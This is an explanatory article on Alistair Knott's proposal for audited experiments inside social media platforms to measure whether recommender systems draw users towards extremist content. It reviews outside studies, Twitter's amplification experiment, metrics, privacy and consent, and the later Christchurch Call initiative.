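# Alistair Knott's proposal for audited experiments on recommender systems inside social media platforms

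## Why Knott argues that recommender effects must be measured inside platforms

Alistair Knott, a professor of artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, argues that researchers can properly measure how recommender systems affect social media users only by running controlled experiments inside the platforms, using the platforms' data. A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the items in a user's feed, learning from the user's past behaviour. In 2021, Knott and his co-authors proposed that companies run such experiments on their own systems while outside researchers check the work. From 2024, they also asked that the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, let approved researchers start experiments themselves.

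Knott has worked on AI and computational linguistics for about thirty years, according to *Alistair Knott*, his profile on the OECD's AI site. He spent most of that time at the University of Otago, which he left in 2022 (Victoria University of Wellington, *Ali Knott*). The proposal took shape at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body with governments as members and working groups of outside experts. Knott led a project on social media governance there with Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), a report from that project, first made the causal argument, and a second report, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022), restated it for policymakers. Both reports give their authors' personal opinions, not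 the views of GPAI or its members.

### The feedback loop

According to Knott and colleagues, a recommender system usually works in two stages. The first stage draws up a shortlist of posts using a table with a row for each user and a column for each post, where each cell holds that user's response to that post. Almost all the cells are empty because each user sees only a tiny fraction of the posts on the platform, so an algorithm estimates the missing responses from how similar users responded to similar posts. A second algorithm then scores each shortlisted post by predicting how much the user will engage with it through clicks, likes, shares, comments or time spent viewing it. Engineers train this second algorithm on logs of past behaviour, correcting it where its predictions were wrong. Companies also train for other goals, such as user satisfaction, and keep the details secret, but Knott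 and colleagues expect engagement to dominate.

People's tastes change, so companies retrain these systems regularly, but the new data consist largely of responses to items that the previous version chose. If a user's feed was mostly football and she clicked on some of it, the system learns that she likes football but almost nothing about her interest in gardening. Companies therefore mix in items about which the system has no strong prediction, a practice called exploration, but some part of every feed still comes from the system's earlier predictions.

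Knott and colleagues take their formal account of the feedback loop between user and recommender from a 2019 model by Jiang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Let μₜ be a function that assigns each item a number for the user's interest in it at time t, and let θₜ be the system's estimate of μₜ. At each step the system recommends a few items. The user's interest in an item rises if she clicks on it and falls if she does not, and the system updates θₜ from the clicks. Her total drift since the start is ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the square root of the summed squared changes in interest over all items. Jiang and colleagues call her interests weakly degenerate if this distance can grow past any limit, and strongly degenerate if, whatever the limit, the distance eventually stays above it. Her interests degenerated fastest when the system's estimate of them was perfect and it always recommended the items she liked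 best. They drifted more slowly when the system was less accurate or explored more.

It is not obvious how much Jiang and colleagues' analysis of recommender systems establishes, because they assume that a user's interests can drift without limit. They then show that a recommender system can speed up the drift of someone whose interests would have drifted anyway.

Knott and colleagues turn to psychology to consider whether real users drift, and in which direction. They cite studies in which social media users were somewhat more inclined to share political messages with moral and emotional language, messages about a political out-group, and falsehoods. These biases are small, but Knott and colleagues worry that they act at every step of the loop. They compare the biases to a slightly misaligned steering wheel, which has a tiny effect at any one moment but eventually takes the car off the road.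 A user might move in this way from angry political content towards terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC), the category of harm the project settled on.

Most drivers with a misaligned wheel correct for it, and users may do the same. Knott and colleagues know that the analogy proves nothing. They decline to draw firm conclusions from models and simulations, but they want measurements because they see a "prima facie cause for concern."

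### What outsiders could measure by 2022

Researchers outside the companies had already tried several methods of measuring the effect. The two GPAI reports find a different fault in each.

Population surveys compare large groups of people. Boxell and colleagues (2017) compared political polarisation with social media use in the United States from 1996 to 2016 and found that polarisation had grown most among people over 65, who used social media less than younger people did. This is evidence against social media as the main cause. But old and young people differ in many other ways. Knott and colleagues mention that older people are more trusting of what they read online, so social media might affect them more even though they use it less.

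Browser logs give more direct evidence about individuals. Flaxman and colleagues (2016) studied the browsing histories of Americans who had agreed to share them, and found that these people got nearly all their news by visiting a favourite outlet directly. Those who reached news through social media used a somewhat more politically segregated set of sources, especially for opinion pieces. But this method only covers people who agree to share their histories, and someone moving towards violent extremism is probably among the least likely to agree.

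Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) worked without volunteers. They used YouTube's public data feed, which outside software can query, to chart recommendations among 800 political channels, and found that these led away from extreme channels and towards mainstream ones. But the feed returned only what YouTube would recommend to an anonymous viewer with no history. Ledwich and Zaitsev thought it unlikely that YouTube treated logged-in viewers very differently. Knott and colleagues answer that the purpose of a recommender system is to treat viewers differently. They are surely right, because recommendations can't form a feedback loop with a viewer's behaviour if the viewer has no history.

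Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) used automated software to follow recommended links on YouTube. They sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three increasingly extreme groups, the "Intellectual Dark Web", the "alt-lite" and the "alt-right". Starting from Intellectual Dark Web channels, the software easily reached alt-lite channels, and from there it sometimes reached alt-right ones. This shows where the links lead, but not whether people follow them, since the software obeyed simple rules and had very little viewing history.

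The nearest thing to an experiment was a study in East Jerusalem by Wolfowicz and colleagues (2021), who recruited young adults new to Twitter whom they considered at risk of radicalisation. For four months, half of them, chosen at random, used accounts linked to their existing social networks, which gave the recommender system information about them. The other half used accounts without these links, which weakened the recommendations. The two groups did not differ overall in radicalisation, but a difference appeared when the researchers took account of whether a person's social network looked inward or outward. Outward-looking users were the more radicalised with normal recommendations, and inward-looking users were with weakened ones. An interaction like this in a small sample is fragile evidence, and the design also depended on people using Twitter as instructed for four months.

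The evidence in 2022 was mixed. On YouTube alone, Ribeiro and colleagues had found a path towards extreme content, while Ledwich and Zaitsev had found the reverse. Knott and colleagues attributed the mixed results partly to real variation between places, periods and populations, and partly to poor methods. It is hard to judge how much each contributed. Whittaker and colleagues (2021) ran the same kinds of automated account on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, and found that only YouTube recommended more far-right content to the account that kept choosing it, which is the kind of disagreement that better methods would not remove.

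### What an A/B test isolates

An A/B test, also called a randomised controlled trial, is an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a system and compares what they do. The estimated effect is the average outcome in one group minus the average in the other. Because users are assigned at random, both groups contain about the same proportions of older and more trusting users, people who are already sliding towards extremism, people whose friends are, and people with traits that no researcher has thought of measuring. News events also affect both groups alike. If the groups are large and one watches more violent propaganda, the only systematic difference that could explain it is the version of the recommender system.

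However long it runs, a browser log cannot show whether recommendations lead someone to watch more and more extreme videos or only reflect what he already wants to watch. An experiment can separate the two by randomly assigning users to two versions of the recommender system, so that the version a user gets does not depend on what he wants. Knott and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the human influencers who recruit on platforms, whom sceptics often name as the real cause. Influencers can reach both groups equally, so if they can exploit one version more easily, the difference comes from the recommender system.

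Companies routinely run A/B tests, mostly to find the version that keeps people on the platform longest. Knott and colleagues argue that using the same tests to look for harm has several advantages. The tests can be very large. Twitter's own experiment, which Huszár and colleagues published in 2022, included more than 57 million accounts. The tests also avoid volunteer bias, because users have accepted them in the terms of service and do not know that they are taking part ("for better or worse", in the words of the 2021 report). The results do not depend on participants following instructions. And the company can see every click, share and comment, and has classifiers that recognise many kinds of harmful content.

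Random assignment works just as well for outside researchers who can alter the feed, but only the company has the scale, the unselected users, the records and the recommender system itself.

Knott and colleagues admit that users in different groups of an A/B test talk to one another, so some of the effect spreads between groups and the measured difference shrinks. They consider this flaw minor. A more awkward problem is that the records contain only behaviour, and Knott and colleagues treat behaviour towards posts as an expression of attitude. That seems fair when a man shares recruitment videos, but less so when he watches them and says nothing, because a researcher would have to ask him to learn what he thinks.

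### Outside experiments since 2024

In 2022 Knott and colleagues wrote that external studies "cannot readily manipulate users' experience of recommender systems". Since then, several external teams have manipulated that experience or come close to doing so.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues fixed the main defect of automated accounts by giving them real people's viewing histories. They took the histories of 125 users from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy consumers of far-right content. For each user, four logged-in bots first watched the same 60 videos from that user's history in the same order, so YouTube's recommender had the same record for each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the user's history, while the other three followed recommendations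 by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the top item in the sidebar. The rule-following bots ended up watching less partisan videos than the real user had, and the gap was widest for the most partisan users. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but persisted longer on the homepage.

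This is real evidence against the idea that YouTube, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019, pushes people to extremes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' own preferences matter most. They also concede that they ran no true field experiment, used only desktop histories, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. A further problem for Knott's question is that the study uses a real user's history to measure what he wanted, and that history already reflects any tastes he acquired from YouTube. Bots also have no tastes, so they cannot show the slow shift in tastes that the feedback loop is supposed to produce.

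Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found a way to change real users' feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without asking X. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Its abstract opens with a premise very like Knott's, that platforms "hold sole power to study the effects of feed ranking algorithms", and then describes a method that doesn't need the platform's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it reached the screen. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitude, and the extension moved the worst posts down or added more of them, depending on the participant's randomly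 assigned group.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and the first three days served as a baseline. Compared with their control groups, participants who then saw less hostile content rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of change in American partisan feeling, but the 95% interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The team could reach only desktop browsers and did not test whether the effect lasted. It also had no access to X's full stock of posts, so the hostile posts it added came from other participants' feeds.

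Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) took the same technique much further in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their extension changed the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 presidential election, and compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, about 1.5 degrees on the same kind of scale. Daily use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, and participants reported somewhat worse experiences. The effect is very small, but a company could use such a ranking for all its users indefinitely.

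Stray and colleagues expect that the effect would be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings itself. Most people use social media on their phones, where the extension does not work. The team also could not see what happens when everybody's feed changes at once, so that friends pass on different posts and creators adapt to the new ranking. These expectations are reasonable, but the experiment could not test them. An ordinary A/B test on a few percent of users would also miss most of the effect on creators, so access to the platform would only partly solve this problem.

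The researchers designed all these rankings themselves. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the first randomised test by outsiders of how X's own algorithm affects political opinions, published in *Nature* as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They used X's built-in option to switch between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of political attitudes. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view President Zelensky of Ukraine favourably. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one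 had no measurable effect, and neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the result is lopsided because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people keep following such accounts after the algorithm is off. If so, this would help explain why an earlier experiment that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect. It would also be a feedback loop of roughly the sort that Knott worries about, since the algorithm's influence would persist through the user's list of followed accounts. However, the positive findings rest on the 1,206 participants who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, who may differ from the rest in ways that the team did not measure.

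The team acknowledges that working independently of X limited the study. For most participants, it had to rely on self-reports that they had kept to the assigned feed (85% said they had, most of the time or always), and the sample was too small to compare effects between kinds of user. As outsiders, the researchers could also test only the two settings that X offered. They could not test what would happen if X trained its system for something other than engagement, which is the experiment most relevant to Knott's concern.

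The claim that only experiments inside a platform can show what a feed does to its users is therefore no longer literally true. In some respects the outside researchers' experiments were better than an ordinary company test, because they asked people what they thought. In *Platform independent experiments on social media* (2025), the commentary that *Science* printed beside the X experiment, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker point out that companies rarely collaborate and that later changes to a platform may invalidate a study's findings. A method that researchers can repeat without permission is clearly attractive in those conditions.

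The case for measuring inside platforms is much stronger for the harm that Knott picked, because browser experiments would include too few of the relevant users. Suppose that one user in ten thousand engages with terrorist content in a given half-year. The sample of Stray and colleagues, the largest of the browser experiments, would contain about one such user. A large platform can assemble two groups of ten million users without asking anyone, and each group would contain about a thousand. Even far-right viewing, a far broader category, dominated only 1.12% of the histories from which Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew, and they remark that users with such histories are unlikely to volunteer for experiments or surveys.

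## How the proposed study would work and who would check it

Knott and colleagues propose a "fact-finding study" on one platform. The company's staff and outside researchers would run it together to find out whether the recommender system affects how users engage with TVEC. They would look for a problem but would not suggest changes to the system. The study would have three phases: design, implementation and publication.

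### From design to publication

In the design phase, the outside researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement and negotiate with three groups inside the company. They work out with engineers what question to ask, what kind of experiment can answer it, how long it will take, what it will cost and what the outsiders need to see. They often have to talk to two teams, because one tunes the recommender system and another detects harmful content. Lawyers check each design against users' privacy, the terms of service and the company's trade secrets. Managers approve the study and its costs, and perhaps the form of the final paper.

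All sides agree on what the paper will report before anyone gathers results. They also pre-register the study, recording its method and hypothesis in advance, so that the company cannot later report only the convenient findings. Pre-registration is a good safeguard, but it cannot prevent a company from negotiating a weak study beforehand. A company that feared the answer could insist on a weak measure, or offer to compare two nearly identical versions of its system, and the study would then reveal very little even if its results were reported in full.

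Company engineers would carry out the study with embedded researchers, outsiders who work inside the company and check that the study runs as designed. In 2021 Knott and colleagues suggested that such a researcher should join the engineering team and work under its guidance and a non-disclosure agreement. She would learn far more about the platform than was published in the paper on the study and could not repeat it, but she could vouch that the team did what the paper describes. The company could instead do all the work itself and have an outsider audit it, but Knott and colleagues think that someone who takes part is better placed to vouch for the result.

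That is probably right, but a researcher who depends on the team for guidance can check only what the team shows her. The non-disclosure agreement would also have to let her say publicly that a study had gone wrong. Otherwise, if she raised no objection, readers could not tell whether she was satisfied with the study or barred from criticizing it.

Finally, the company staff and the outsiders publish a scientific paper together. In 2021 the public knew about companies' internal research mostly from leaks. The journalist Karen Hao had quoted former Facebook employees who said that "study after study" linked engagement-maximising models to polarisation, and the whistleblower Frances Haugen had described other internal findings. Knott and colleagues applaud both women but complain that the public hears of such findings in the vaguest terms and that nobody can substantiate them. A paper would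 give the methods and the numbers. It would also help smaller companies that cannot afford research of their own.

### Twitter's experiment as the template

Twitter had already run an experiment of this kind. When it introduced a personalised home feed in 2016, it randomly chose 1% of accounts to stay on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues compared this control group with a treatment group, a random 4% of accounts that had the personalised feed. By June 2020 the control group had 11,617,373 accounts and the treatment group had 46,470,596. Many were dormant, and only about 12 million of the 58 million logged in during a given week.

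The team counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For any set of tweets, such as those of one party's politicians, let *t* be the number of treatment users who saw at least one of them on a given day, and *c* the number of control users who did. The amplification of the set is

(*t* + 1) / (4*c* + 1) − 1,

expressed as a percentage. The 4 corrects for the larger treatment group, and the added ones avoid division by zero. If 800 treatment users and 100 control users saw a party's tweets, for example, the amplification would be about 100%, so personalisation would have doubled the party's reach.

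Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries. Personalisation increased the reach of every major party they examined, in some cases by more than 200%. In six of the countries it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada it increased reach by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not significant. But among individual politicians, amplification was not significantly associated with party. Both results can be true because members of one party may share much of their audience, so the party's combined reach can grow by more or less than its members' individual figures suggest.

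In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues again found that right-leaning accounts got wider exposure in algorithmic feeds. Their data came from after Twitter changed owners but before it became X.

Huszár and colleagues also found that far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. This counts against the simplest version of Knott's worry, that a recommender system favours whatever is most extreme. Knott and colleagues reply that extreme parties still gained some reach, and that if only a small minority of users were moving towards extremes, they would barely affect these totals. The second point is good, but the first is weaker because the personalised feed added tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, which tends to widen the reach of many kinds of tweet.

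In the supplement to their 2021 preprint, Huszár and colleagues explain that users in the control group still received personalised search results, trends, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. Users in the treatment group could switch to the newest-first feed on their phones and still be counted as treated. Both probably made the measured effects smaller than the full effect of personalisation.

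### A new test or stored logs

At Twitter, the fact-finding study could have reused this experiment, with TVEC and related content instead of politicians' tweets. On Facebook or YouTube, Knott and colleagues expected to compare versions of the recommender system in A/B tests. They originally planned only to add some measurements to tests the company was running anyway, so users would notice no difference.

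Companies objected that they remove TVEC too fast for anyone to study how users respond to it. Knott and colleagues answer that the team can use stored logs from an old A/B test instead of a live one. Those logs may include views of posts that the platform only later recognised as TVEC. This is a clever solution, although posts that escaped detection for a while may not be typical of TVEC.

Logs have drawbacks too. The company can look at the results before it agrees to the study, which makes pre-registration much less reassuring. Logs also make it harder to study the users who matter most. Knott and colleagues suggest asking how a recommender system affects people who already had particular habits, such as viewing some extreme content, when the test began. By 2020 some accounts in Twitter's experiment had spent four years on their assigned feed, so sorting users by their habits in 2020 would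 partly sort them by the feed's effects. Researchers would need logs from 2016, and accounts created during the experiment have no earlier behaviour to examine.

Companies can also use records from a period when the existing recommender system chose items partly at random to estimate how users would respond to a system that nobody has deployed. If the old system showed a post with probability *p* and the new one would show it with probability *q*, the estimate weights each recorded response by *q*/*p*. Knott and colleagues suggest that such models could help find versions worth comparing in a real test. They would be a poor replacement for a real test, because the weights multiply at each step of the feedback loop, and after months of recommendations a few users would dominate the estimate.

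### Endpoint and pathway metrics

The team must also choose its metrics. Knott and colleagues distinguish endpoint metrics, which measure engagement with terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC) itself, from pathway metrics, which measure engagement with content close to it, such as hate speech.

For an endpoint metric, the platform can count searches for TVEC (without showing any in the results), attempts to post or share it, and views recorded in old logs. Knott and colleagues consider these measures highly valid but low in statistical power, because few people engage with TVEC. Even their validity is limited, since in a 2021 survey by Frissen that they cite, 36% of young adults said they had searched for ISIS beheading videos, and most of them were surely just curious.

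Pathway metrics register far more people. The team could count engagement with the "borderline" posts that platforms demote but don't remove, such as those in Facebook's category for groups associated with violent conspiracy networks like QAnon. Or it could have software score every post from 0 (unrelated to TVEC) to 1 (TVEC itself), then compare the study groups' average scores and how fast they rise. The team could also score posts for hatred, moral outrage, falsehood or references to a political out-group.

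Measures like these can detect differences between feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) found that tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political out-groups, than tweets in a chronological feed. Readers also felt worse about their political out-group after reading them.

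How such a difference relates to terrorism is much less clear. Users of one version could average 0.1 on the TVEC scale and users of another 0.2 even if nobody in either group will ever look at TVEC. Knott and colleagues propose two ways to find out.

One way to validate the metric is to study the logs of users who did eventually engage with TVEC, using Cox regression, a method that medical researchers use to compare treatments. The model estimates how a user's present behaviour changes the rate at which such engagement begins. The team can then plot the probability that a user has still not engaged with TVEC after each length of time. If this curve falls faster for users with high pathway scores, that supports the metric. Knott and colleagues want to use the model only for this validation, and never to make predictions about individuals. But a company that had built the model could also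 use it to make such predictions, and they concede that this needs more thought.

Their other test is whether the recommender system has the same effect at every point on the scale. The effect is homogeneous if the amount of exposure that moves users from *x* to *x* + *n* also moves users from *x* + *k* to *x* + *k* + *n*, for every *k* that stays on the scale. Knott and colleagues argue that if this holds at several midway points, one can expect "by induction" that it holds up to 1. But this is extrapolation, and the step from hateful posts to terrorist propaganda, for which there is the least data, may be unlike all the earlier steps.

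Platforms are also hard to compare on pathway metrics. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, points out that there is no accepted definition of borderline content. Each platform defines it by its own rules, so GIFCT (2022) expects comparisons between platforms to be "highly challenging". This matters less within a single A/B test, because the same classifier labels the posts that both groups see.

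An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of metric depends on the size of the groups. Suppose that a company randomly assigns a million users to version A of its recommender system and a million to version B, and that 2,000 users of A and 2,300 users of B engage with borderline content. The rates are 0.20% and 0.23%, so the difference is 0.03 percentage points. Its standard error is

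√(0.0020 × 0.9980 / 1,000,000 + 0.0023 × 0.9977 / 1,000,000),

or about 0.0066 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 0.017 to 0.043 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 volunteers in each group, about two people in each would engage. The interval would extend about 0.4 percentage points either side, more than ten times the difference itself, and nobody could see an effect.

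If 100 users of A and 115 users of B engaged with TVEC itself, that would be the same 15% increase. But the 95% interval for the difference would run from 14 fewer users to 44 more, so even a million users per group would be too few to tell whether the groups really differed. With ten million per group, the counts would be 1,000 and 1,150, and the difference would be clear. The 2021 plan covered only New Zealand, which has about five million people, so a study there would probably have had to rely on pathway metrics. In 2022 Knott and colleagues extended the project to more countries.

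### Company software and contact between users

Companies build their A/B testing software to improve their products, and it may not easily measure an arbitrary behaviour such as engagement with hate speech. Knott and colleagues expect the study to need only small extensions to existing systems, and engineers from several companies had told them informally that the methods were feasible. The industry working group where this objection came up included no engineers, so it could not settle the question, which would require a trial inside a company.

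Contact between users in different groups is a serious problem, though Knott and colleagues treat it as a minor flaw. The usual analysis of an experiment assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on which version somebody else receives. On Twitter it does, because control users see what treatment users share. Knott and colleagues reply that statisticians have ways to deal with this. But Huszár and colleagues considered such methods and rejected them because the methods could not guarantee unbiased estimates in a system as complex as Twitter's.

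The contact also changes what the experiment measures, because almost everyone a control user followed was on the personalised feed. Twitter's experiment shows what happens when one person leaves that feed while everybody else stays. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if Twitter abolished the feed. This flaw is tolerable if the question is whether a company's choices affect its users at all, because an effect that appears despite the contact is probably real.

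### Missing baselines and hidden trade-offs

Twitter could compare its recommender system with a chronological feed, but many platforms have no such alternative. Newest-first order would be useless on YouTube or Spotify. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (2022), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani doubt that laws should use the word "amplification", because its meaning is often unclear. Their *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023) lists three common meanings, including comparison with a baseline algorithm, and considers the term too ambiguous for law. *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation* (Stray, 2022) describes an American bill that would have protected platforms from liability if they sorted posts chronologically or by average user rating. These orderings would produce quite different feeds, and neither is obviously neutral.

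Knott and colleagues agree that there is often no baseline, but argue that a company can still compare versions of its recommender system with one another. They draw an analogy with road safety, where no particular speed limit is neutral but governments still need accident statistics to choose between limits. If versions of the recommender system differ in their effects on TVEC, the company has some control over those effects. Whether it has that control is, in their view, the most important thing the public does not know.

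This reply succeeds when the study finds a difference between the versions. If it finds none, the versions may all be harmless or all equally harmful, and the result would not show which. Equal harm is quite possible if a company has trained every version for engagement, so the choice of versions in the design phase matters as much as the choice of metric.

Stray and other colleagues also object to measuring a single harm, because changes to a recommender system can reduce one harm while causing another or removing a benefit. For instance, a company might cut engagement with borderline content by showing less of all kinds of political news, which would look like a success in a fact-finding study that measured only borderline content. Knott and colleagues accept that the debate should eventually be about such trade-offs, but they say it cannot begin until the public has good data on at least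 one effect. They also argue that holding companies accountable requires specific measures of harm.

Both sides are right, and the study could easily reduce the disagreement by measuring several outcomes. Once a company has assigned users to groups and logged what they do, this takes little more work than measuring one. The team could pre-register TVEC as the main outcome and also report news consumption, time on the platform and user satisfaction.

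### Privacy and consent

The published results would pose little risk to privacy, since they would be averages over very large groups. They would also describe the effects of the recommender system without revealing how it works. People in the industry working group worried more about what the embedded researchers would see. A list of users who view extremist material is among the most sensitive data a platform can hold, and a non-disclosure agreement forbids researchers from sharing such data but doesn't prevent them from seeing it.

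Knott and colleagues leave the details to the company's lawyers in the design phase. They add that privacy-enhancing software, which lets outsiders query a dataset without receiving a copy, might make embedded researchers unnecessary in some studies. An auditor would still need some access to the company's systems, but may not need to identify anyone, since she could check the random assignment and the calculations with names and posts removed.

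Knott and colleagues changed their position on consent. In 2022 they relied largely on the terms of service. Twitter had reasoned similarly. It had created its control group to improve its algorithm, not for research, so its legal and privacy teams, rather than an ethics board, reviewed the study and decided that users needed no further notice or consent. Knott and colleagues inferred that consent is required for the change a company makes to a user's feed, not for the questions researchers later ask about it. They acknowledged that this needed more discussion.

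Inferring consent from users' acceptance of a platform's terms is reasonable for studies of old logs, because these change nothing for the users. It is much less convincing for a new test that outsiders design, since few people who accept the terms expect to become subjects in research on extremism. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Governance Policy Brief*, call explicit consent "vital" for tests that outside researchers start. They also ask for an ethics review, which companies' own A/B tests often lack.

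Knott and colleagues model the rules on medical trials, in which researchers test a company's product on consenting people, register the trial publicly and publish the results. Reviewers would choose among proposals much as research funders do, approve only a limited number, and check that the researchers had no commercial interest in the outcome. The researchers would test each new version first in a simulation of the platform, where one was available, then on the company's own evaluators, and only then on users. The comparison with medicine is helpful but imperfect, because doctors usually hope that a new treatment will do good, while some of these tests would look for harm. Knott and colleagues accept that such tests need great caution.

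These rules would protect users much better, but requiring explicit consent brings back the volunteer bias that platform experiments were supposed to avoid. A platform could still recruit enormous groups, but they might include hardly any of the users who matter most for TVEC. Knott and colleagues want researchers to be able to reanalyse old tests as well as run new ones. For TVEC, the old tests may still be the better option because they include people who would never volunteer, even though they compare only the versions that the company chose to try.

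## What happened when platforms were asked to take part

Twitter came closest to agreeing. The New Zealand government had worked closely with the company since March 2019, when a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the attack live. The government arranged talks between Twitter and Knott's group, which met several times with the company's machine-learning ethics team. According to Knott and colleagues, Twitter then offered informally to run the fact-finding study, using the method from its own experiment on political content.

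Twitter wanted to combine the study with its OpenMined partnership, announced in January 2022. OpenMined is a non-profit that makes software for analysing data without seeing them. In *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*, OpenMined called Twitter's political experiment a perfect example of the research it hoped to support. But the talks about using the software for Knott's study lapsed.

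### Three pilots and a summit

Knott also joined a technical working group at GIFCT, the industry's counter-terrorism forum. The group's members came from two large technology companies, several governments, citizens' groups and universities. In 2022 they drew up three pilot studies for companies to run, including Knott's fact-finding study.

Another pilot would create simulated users with different habits and record which habits led the recommender system to offer them content close to TVEC. This posed no risk to real people's privacy, but the group found no company simulation with good enough access controls for outsiders. Knott and colleagues doubted that simulated users were needed. They argued that an algorithm's output depends only on its input, so records of real users could answer the question without an experiment. That is true if the records contain everything the algorithm uses.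 Otherwise, a habit may seem to cause recommendations that really come from the missing information.

The remaining pilot, which would compare recommendations of a post before and after moderators flagged or removed it, met the most resistance. Companies would have had to store their data in a new format, and some members feared that tables this detailed could let someone identify individual users.

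The group recommended that GIFCT arrange meetings with selected companies about the technical and legal sides of Knott's study. By November 2022, Knott and colleagues knew of no planned meetings, and GIFCT had no working group on algorithms for the following year.

Governments were more enthusiastic. In September 2022 Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, in which New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft would support OpenMined's work. She announced it in New York at a summit of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that she and Emmanuel Macron had founded after the attack. New Zealand committed NZ$917,000, according to Cabinet papers that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) released as *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022).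 The papers describe a tool that "could help overcome regulatory and commercial obstacles to independent research". Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

Meta, Google and TikTok did not join, as Rawhiti-Connell pointed out the next day in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*. Ardern answered that the tool, once built, could work on many platforms. But a company that does not want outsiders to study it has no reason to install the tool.

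### How OpenMined's software answers questions

The software, PySyft, runs on a server the company controls. The company loads its data there, such as a log of recommendations, and gives the researcher mock data with the same structure. She writes her analysis on the mock data and submits the code with an explanation of her question. If the company's staff approve the code, the server runs it on the real data and she receives only the result.

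Even a result can reveal something about a person. Suppose that a researcher asks how many users in a town watched a video, and then asks again leaving out one resident. If the count falls by one, she knows that he watched it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records, and any set *S* of possible results,

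P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

When ε is small, any result is almost as likely with that person's records as without them. Each query uses some ε, and the company sets the total a researcher may use, called the privacy budget.

In a very large study, the noise would hardly affect the main comparison. With ε = 0.1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 users to each count. In the invented example with ten million users per group, this would raise the standard error of the 150-person difference in TVEC engagement from about 46 to about 50. With a million users per group and counts of 100 and 115, the same noise would raise it from about 15 to about 25. Breaking the results down by users' earlier habits would take more queries on smaller groups. A company could therefore make the most interesting questions unanswerable by setting a small privacy budget,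 without refusing any of them.

Knott and colleagues welcomed the software but said their study did not need it, since Twitter had published its political experiment without it. They worried about delay, because legislators were already writing rules for platforms and could have used the results of a pilot. They also thought the software could not replace talks with company engineers.

Keeping the two projects separate was right, because PySyft lets outsiders safely analyse what a company has recorded but does not assign anyone to a different feed. If the company loads logs from an A/B test, a researcher can use them to estimate the recommender system's effect. With ordinary logs, she faces the same problem as with browser histories.

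### What the initiative delivered

The NZ Herald dates Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to 27 October 2022, about five weeks after the summit. According to The Spinoff's *'Unknown territory'*, one of the first people he fired was Vijaya Gadde, the company's head of legal and policy, who had welcomed the initiative as a "key building block". An article in The Conversation reported that he also fired people from the ethics team that had dealt with Knott's group. Twitter's offer had been informal, and several of the people who might have honoured it no longer worked there.

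OpenMined continued with other companies. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, the first phase ended in November 2023. In that phase, OpenMined installed PySyft at the French video platform Dailymotion and at Microsoft-owned LinkedIn, and four outside researchers sent queries. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, also mention a similar collaboration with Twitter, which the case study doesn't list.

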